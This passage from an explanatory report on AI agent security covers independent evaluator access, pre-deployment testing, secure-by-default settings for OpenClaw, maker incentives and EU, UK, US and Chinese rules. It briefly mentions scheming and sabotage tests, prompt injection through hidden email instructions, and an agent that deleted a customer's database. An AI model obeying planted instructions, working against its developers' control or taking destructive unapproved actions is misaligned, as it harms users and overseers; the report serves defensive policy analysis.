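- For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research tested for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. These are tendencies of the model, and Apollo's results don't show whether a particular product asks before it deletes a file.

Anthropic's figures are useful because it describes the environments in which it measured them, but those environments are Anthropic's own set-ups. PocketOS was running Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, another company's product, with a token that its staff had left on the machine. PocketOS could not have used either of the Opus 4.6 results above to estimate the risk of losing its database.

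Testing is difficult partly because no single company controls the whole agent. The model's developer doesn't know which tools a customer will connect, the maker of the product usually can't see how the model works inside, and the customer sets the permissions. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that few evaluations test the complete agent. A good test of one model is therefore useful to the makers of many products, but someone still has to test each combination of model, product, tools and permissions.

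Even products from the same company can behave differently. A tester who examined only ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, which asks for approval, would misjudge its agent mode, where Michael and Roesner couldn't set any permissions.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that test reports state the model, tools, memory, guardrails and level of autonomy. With that information, the surveyors could at least see whether a tested agent resembled theirs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) starts from failures instead. It merges duplicates among 487 public disclosures and sorts the incidents by cause, so that testers can look for causes their own tests leave out. It can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble.

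Governments have started to work on common methods for testing agents. AISI took part in a joint testing exercise with the European Commission and public bodies from seven other countries. The exercise was meant to develop good practice, which should help later tests, but it did not certify any product.

Safety testing could lag behind deployment in several ways, and the best-supported is that what developers test differs from what customers install. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards, and default settings, add-ons and runtimes have each changed the outcome of an attack or a task.

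### What outside assessors can see and publish

In November 2025, OpenAI's contracts with outside testers required them to submit their publications for review and get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said the review was meant to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered testers payment that never depended on the results, and some declined it.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive improved access, similar to an employee's.

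EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access.

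A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table shows what each assessor studies, with METR's finished work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
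| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models work against their developers' control | Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | the first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
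| Goodfire at OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

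The redactions are a more serious limit, because they apply even where access is good. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check most of the evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee in December that the missing information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the redactions also protect its commercial secrets.

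*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often agree to such delays so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before it is fixed. But customers go on using the product without a warning during the delay. EchoLeak took five months to fix.

The assessors' choice of subjects matters more to the surveying office than any of these restrictions. They are studying models in training, models used inside AI companies and the speed of AI research. That work is mostly relevant to rogue AI. None of the assessments in the table covers whether an agent's sandbox is on when a customer installs it.

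Independent tests of shipped products come mainly from universities and security companies, which choose their own targets and don't need a developer's permission to publish. They can examine an open-source agent such as OpenClaw closely, but they have to study closed products from outside, and many of the security companies sell remedies for the problems they find. Independent testing is growing, but the people with the deepest access to the products are not testing default settings.

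### Whether organisations test agents before using them

An organisation can make up for some missing tests by trying an agent before deploying it. Official business surveys mainly record whether businesses use AI, so most figures on testing come from groups with a commercial interest.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with Accenture, which sells security services, reports that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. About 40% reviewed their tools periodically, and 24% assessed them once. The survey covers AI tools in general, and an organisation can have a process without having tested a particular agent.

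*State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, found that only 14.4% of respondents said all of their organisation's agents went live with full approval from security or IT staff. The other 85.6% could include organisations that approved most of their agents. An IT department can also approve an agent without running it, so approval doesn't show that the agent was tested.

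The two surveys measure different things, but both suggest that many organisations start using AI tools without a security check. The share is probably higher among small firms. The surveying office has no security department, so its manager would most likely rely on whatever tests the maker had run.

A trial run is still worth doing, but it can mislead if it is easier than the real job. Summer Yue's weeks of trials on a small mailbox did not show how OpenClaw would behave in her much larger real mailbox. The surveyors would learn more from a full-size copy of their mailbox, with the agent unable to send anything.

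## Safer defaults and who can require them

Software is secure by default if its protective settings are on unless someone turns them off. Unlike a full-size trial, which protects one office, safer settings shipped by the maker protect every customer who never runs a trial or opens the settings page.

### What a safer configuration contains

| Setting | OpenClaw as shipped | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
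| Login | local connections only, with a token; container images accept outside connections | a login for every connection, in containers too |
| Sandbox | off | on, with access to one working folder |
| Credentials | unencrypted on disk | narrow, expiring, and out of the agent's reach |
| Approval | none for commands | for actions that nobody can easily undo |
| Logs | kept where the agent can alter them | kept where it can't |

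Most of the right-hand column also appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that security agencies from five countries wrote together. It recommends credentials that expire when a job ends and human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that judges its own actions could decide that none of them need it. The agent should also be unable to write to its logs or expand its own permissions.

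A maker can ship an agent with safer defaults. NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that runs inside a locked container, applies its restrictions before the agent starts, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026). The agent can write to only two folders. If it tries to contact an address that isn't on its approved list, the software blocks the connection and asks the operator.

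### Installing it in the surveying office

Suppose the surveyors start again with a safer package. The office manager creates a separate account on the computer for the agent, so the payroll folder is out of reach from the start. The installer generates a login token and accepts connections only from that computer. The manager approves one colleague, and each of them gets a separate conversation with the agent. (OpenClaw's command-line setup already separates conversations unless the owner has chosen otherwise, although the underlying default is a shared one.)

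The sandbox is on, and the installer asks which folder the agent needs. The manager creates one containing only the job spreadsheet. The agent's own configuration files stay outside that folder, so a malicious email can't get the agent to rewrite them. The network list allows connections only to the mail server, the accounting program and the model's provider.

Next, the manager creates an accounting token that can enter bills but not pay them, and sets it to expire after 30 days. If the accounting program doesn't offer such a token, the manager can have the agent prepare entries for a person to import.

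The *Security* page of OpenClaw's documentation also suggests having a "reader agent" with no tools summarise text from strangers and pass the summary to the main agent. In the office, the reader would extract the supplier's name, invoice number and amount from the email. An instruction hidden in the email could still distort the summary, but the reader could not act on it.

When an invoice arrives, the agent books it and replies to the supplier's address on file. If the invoice gives a new bank account, the agent stops, and the manager phones the supplier on a number the office already had. Nobody has to approve the forty routine steps before and after that check. The agent may still book the invoice to the wrong job, but the manager can correct the mistake, and the log shows when it happened.

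### What the protections cost

Tighter settings stop some useful work. OpenClaw publishes a "hardened baseline" that an owner can supposedly apply in 60 seconds. This baseline turns off the tools for files, commands and automation, so the surveyors' agent could chat about an invoice but not open the job spreadsheet. The owner then has to turn tools back on one by one. A community guide, digitalknk's *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, tells owners to back up first, because hardening can break chat channels or lock out a device they forgot they had paired.

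Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL, the design that separates trusted from untrusted text, completed 77% of tasks on a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That seven-point loss is modest for a payments clerk but annoying for somebody who wants help with everything. The test used prepared tasks, so the loss in a real office could be larger or smaller.

Approval prompts took up about two hours of a five-day week for the OpenClaw owner who complained about them. A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, because commands that can't reach anything valuable don't need approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own staff's use of Claude Code. This is an internal figure from programmers, but it suggests that a maker can sometimes provide both safety and convenience.

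Users may also switch protections off, as that owner did and as many Claude Code users have done for some commands. They probably won't keep protections that constantly interrupt them, but they are much more likely to keep a sandbox that already includes the right folder.

### The argument over opting in

OpenClaw's developers defend their open default. In their documentation, they call running commands without approval "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). Their security model first controls who may talk to the agent, then limits where it can act, and assumes that somebody can manipulate the AI model. They expect each installation to have one trusted owner, who installed the agent to get things done and can already run any command on the computer without asking permission.

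There is a reasonable argument for permissive defaults. A newcomer whose agent can't open a file may give up, or may copy a forum configuration that turns off every safeguard. Frequent prompts also lead to approval fatigue, and an owner who experiments on a spare computer has little to lose.

This approach is weak because it assumes that trusting the owner is enough. The same documentation warns that an agent can read hostile instructions even if only its owner can message it. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call such agents "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted text, independent action, add-ons and privileged access. Each is manageable alone, but together they let a stranger's text trigger commands on the owner's machine. Li and colleagues did not test the design framework they propose, but the attacks by Pirch and colleagues support their diagnosis.

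*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes human error among its security principles and recommends designing protections on the expectation that people will misunderstand permission prompts and write policies that are too broad. This favours turning protections on by default and letting users opt out, because a beginner may not know that a sandbox exists, while an expert who needs full access can turn it off in a minute.

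The case for turning protections on by default and letting users opt out is strongest for the sandbox, which works without the user's attention. The case is weaker for approval prompts because they need attention every time, so makers should save them for the few actions that justify an interruption.

OpenClaw's published repair tool doesn't close this gap. Its automatic fixes restrict open group chats and tighten file permissions but don't change the sandbox or command approvals. Its audit warns about unrestricted commands but describes them as the chosen default.

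### Why makers may underprovide security

The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that weak security often comes from incentives, not a lack of technical knowledge. In a market where the most popular product attracts the most add-ons and users, a company gains by shipping early and fixing security later. Customers can see whether setup is easy, but they can't easily see whether the product is secure, so they won't pay much extra for security.

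Suppose a safer default prevents b dollars of expected losses per user each year. It costs the maker g dollars in lost sign-ups and extra support, and costs users u dollars in inconvenience. The default is worth having if

b > g + u.

But if the maker bears only a share s of the losses, it gains from the change only if

s × b > g.

In an invented example, a safer default prevents $40 in losses per user (b), costs the maker $5 (g) and has $10 in other costs (u), for a net benefit of $25. A maker that bears 5% of the losses saves $2 and spends $5, so it leaves the protection off. The change would save the maker money only if it bore more than 12.5% of the losses. Some of the prevented losses, such as those from a worm, would also have fallen on other people.

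The model leaves out pride, professional ethics and fear of embarrassment, which matter a lot in open-source projects. OpenClaw's developers document its risks in far more detail than a company that cared only about growth would. Still, the incentives help explain why version 2.0 made installation easier but kept the sandbox off by default.

Four pressures work in the other direction.

Software licences usually disclaim **liability**, and OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is". The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make that harder for commercial software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and a court can consider security requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. But it protects individuals, mainly against injury, damaged property and lost personal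 data. The surveyors couldn't use it to recover business files, and a family couldn't use it merely because an agent paid the wrong company. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

**Insurance** can give customers a reason to care about settings before anything goes wrong. Many cyber insurers already ask applicants whether they use two-factor authentication, and they could also ask whether applicants run agents in sandboxes. But insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude losses related to AI. One of the industry's worries was that a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once, which can happen when every customer gets the same default settings.

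**Large customers** can refuse to buy. Fortune expected big companies to adopt OpenClaw slowly, though one security executive doubted that anyone could suppress people's curiosity about it. If a hospital insists on a sandbox, the maker may find it simplest to ship the sandboxed version to everyone, and the surveyors would then benefit without negotiating. But the maker could instead sell that version only as an enterprise edition.

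**Reputation** pushes companies to act fastest when the public can see who failed. A week after PocketOS lost its database, Railway began delaying deletions made through its API, and Mage AI turned on its login after Microsoft reported the problem. A stolen password that turns up months later puts much less pressure on anyone, because the victim may never connect the theft with the agent.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

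The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to legally requiring that agents ship with safe settings. From December 11, 2027, makers must sell products with digital elements "with a secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Security updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. The product must also control access, limit attackers' ways in and record relevant activity.

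The Act doesn't mention sandboxes or approval prompts. Its requirements apply "where applicable", based on the maker's own risk assessment. Following OpenClaw's reasoning, a maker could use that flexibility to argue that running commands freely is the product's purpose. A regulator could answer that the Act also requires designs that reduce the impact of an incident. The question will stay open until technical standards or enforcement cases settle it.

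Whether the Act covers an agent depends first on where the agent runs. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software they only access remotely. An agent that a company sells for installation on a laptop is therefore covered, while one that works entirely through a website is not. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that the guidance isn't binding but expects the authorities to rely on it.

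Many agents are partly installed and partly hosted. The Act also covers remote processing that the maker designed, or had designed, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Claude Code runs on the user's machine but depends on Anthropic's servers, so both parts are probably covered. When OpenClaw sends text to a model from an unrelated company, that company's service probably isn't part of the product. Larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate EU directive, NIS2, but it doesn't require them to ship each agent with a sandbox turned on.

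The Act covers free open-source software only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, which can include charging for support or using the software to sell other services. A non-profit that spends all its surplus on its non-profit aims isn't acting commercially when it develops open-source software. If the OpenClaw Foundation fits that description, it won't have to meet the secure-by-default duty. It might still count as an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and don't face the Act's fines.

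A company that builds a paid product on OpenClaw, by contrast, has the full duties of a manufacturer. If it breaches them, it can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two offices could therefore run almost the same code, but only one would have a supplier legally required to turn on the protections.

Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Jones Day notes that this duty covers products already on the market. The secure-by-default duty applies to those older products only if the maker substantially modifies them after December 11, 2027. An agent updated every few days probably won't stay exempt for long.

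The European Union also lists browsers, general-purpose smart home assistants and smart door locks as important products, which have to go through stricter checks. These checks could help the office manager more at home than at work, because the list includes home assistants but not invoice agents.

### The UK password law and American consumer law

The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect for connected consumer products on April 29, 2024. It bans universal default passwords, so each device must have its own password or let the user choose one. Makers must also publish a way to report security problems and state how long they will provide updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

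The law was a direct response to the weakness that Mirai exploited. It covers devices and the software that comes with them, such as a smart speaker with a built-in assistant. It doesn't cover an agent that someone downloads onto a laptop, and it exempts most laptops and desktop computers. Even if it applied to OpenClaw, a token that the setup program generates separately for each owner would probably satisfy the password rule.

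| Rule | Paid agent that users install | Agent used only through a website | Non-commercial open-source agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU secure-by-default duty, from December 11, 2027 | covered | not covered | not covered; lighter duties for some foundations |
| EU reporting duty, since September 11, 2026 | covered | not covered | limited duties for some foundations |
| UK password ban, since April 29, 2024 | only if built into a covered device | not covered | only if built into a covered device |

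The United States has no general federal law like these, though since 2020 California has required connected devices to have unique passwords or make users set their own. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2016 it used that power against ASUS, which had shipped routers with "admin" as both user name and password. The setup for the routers' home storage feature also suggested a default setting that let anyone on the internet read the customer's files. ASUS agreed to run a security programme with outside audits for 20 years. The FTC could bring a similar case over an agent, but only after customers had started using it.

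### What the AI laws leave out

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by use and by model. Its security requirements for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They don't cover an agent that records invoices, because that use isn't listed. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. None of these duties directly requires the company that packages an agent to turn on a sandbox or remove a shared login.

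California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws concentrate on catastrophic harm. California sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

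The state laws would apply if a frontier model escaped its developer's control, but PocketOS's loss was far too small for them to cover. They also apply to the model's developer, but another company often chooses the settings. They don't cover an open-source agent maker that trains no models. The Cyber Resilience Act is therefore more relevant to default settings than any of the three AI laws, even though it is a general law for products ranging from toys to firewalls.

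### Official guidance

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary. In it, the agencies ask makers to build in fail-safe defaults, and ask organisations to expand an agent's access gradually and keep the ability to reverse its actions.

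The document's section on secure defaults covers less than its title suggests. It mainly recommends that an agent stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. This works only if something recognises the uncertainty, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently did not recognise any. The document's advice on isolation and minimal privileges would help more, because it limits what an agent can do even when it is confident and wrong.

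The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice. Taken literally, this would rule out agents with access to a mailbox or accounting program, which many people want. The advice is sensible while security practices are immature, but an office that ignores it still needs to know how to reduce the risk of using an agent for invoices.

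The business site New Business carries more practical British advice, including giving agents access for the shortest time possible and designing applications with safe configurations. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (May 28, 2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore acknowledges "real productivity benefits" along with serious risks, and refers readers to a government case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly.

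None of this guidance requires a maker to change a setting, but it can influence contracts because a large customer can copy the recommendations into its purchasing requirements.

### China's notices and restrictions

Chinese authorities warned about OpenClaw's defaults earlier than most. On February 5, 2026, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that "default or improper configurations" exposed OpenClaw instances to attacks and data leaks, according to CGTN (2026). On March 10, the national cyber emergency centre called OpenClaw's default security settings relatively weak and warned about excessive system privileges, TechNode (2026) reported.

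A notice to industrial companies, carried by Huanqiu the same month, warned that OpenClaw could send wrong commands to production equipment and that malicious add-ons could steal industrial drawings. It said companies should not, in principle, give the agent system-level permissions. It also said that leaving the default network setting unchanged, without effective protection at the edge of the company's network, could expose the control page to the internet.

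That last warning fits OpenClaw's container images but seems wrong for ordinary installations, which, according to the documentation, accept only local connections. A checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* (roughly, "Checking the network security risks of OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents") says the gateway's login is off by default. This may refer to an early version, because OpenClaw removed the option to run without a login in January. The checklist's other advice is sound. It recommends using a separate account with few privileges and a random token of at least 32 characters, and replacing any keys that OpenClaw has stored as plain text.

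By October, the overview in OpenClaw's *Security* said that the software "ships with conservative defaults" and that owners who keep them are "in good shape". This appears to contradict the emergency centre's judgement partly because the two are about different settings. OpenClaw's defaults restrict who can contact the agent but put few limits on what it can then do. An owner who reads only the overview could easily miss how much the agent is allowed to do.

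The March restrictions on OpenClaw in state bodies and banks went further than these warnings. Reported reasons included data leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. These institutions restricted software on their own machines, unlike the American banks that later kept customers' agents out of accounts. The restrictions weren't a national rejection of agents, because local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw at the same time.

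A workplace ban takes effect quickly and doesn't depend on the maker's cooperation, but it protects only the workplaces it covers. Everyone else who installs OpenClaw, such as a family in Shanghai or a surveying office in Leeds, still gets the same default settings.

### Whether changing a default reduces harm

The best before-and-after evidence for safer defaults comes from online accounts. In 2021, Google began automatically turning on two-step verification. In February 2022, it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that compromises among those accounts had fallen by half. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations using its "security defaults", which include a second login step, had 80% fewer compromises than its customers overall. It also said that most customers left the defaults on.

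Both companies were reporting on their own products. Microsoft's comparison is weaker than Google's because organisations with the defaults may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, the effects are large and hard to explain if most users turn off protections that inconvenience them.

Attackers may also respond to a safer default by changing methods. Criminals had long used macros, which are small programs inside documents, to deliver malware. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that Office would block certain macros by default. The security company Proofpoint found that between October 2021 and June 2022, attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66%, while their use of other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts, rose by nearly 175%. The new default made macros much less useful to attackers, but the total harm probably fell by less than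 66%.

A safer default can also fail to reach old installations. In 2015, John Matherly, founder of the internet scanning service Shodan, found tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases. Many ran versions that accepted only local connections by default. Matherly suggested that some owners had upgraded the program but kept their old, insecure configuration files. A decade later, PraisonAI's sample deployment file created the same problem for agents.

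Evidence of this kind is harder to find for connected devices. The UK password law should make new malware like Mirai less effective against recent products, but millions of older devices are still in use, and attackers also exploit software flaws that a unique password doesn't fix. A fall in infections after April 2024 would therefore be difficult to attribute to the law.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm in every laboratory test, but nobody has shown how many real losses a sandbox prevents when it is on by default. An AI agent's maker could find out by turning the sandbox on for a random half of new installations, then comparing how many owners in each group kept the setting, how many finished their tasks and how many had to restore lost files.
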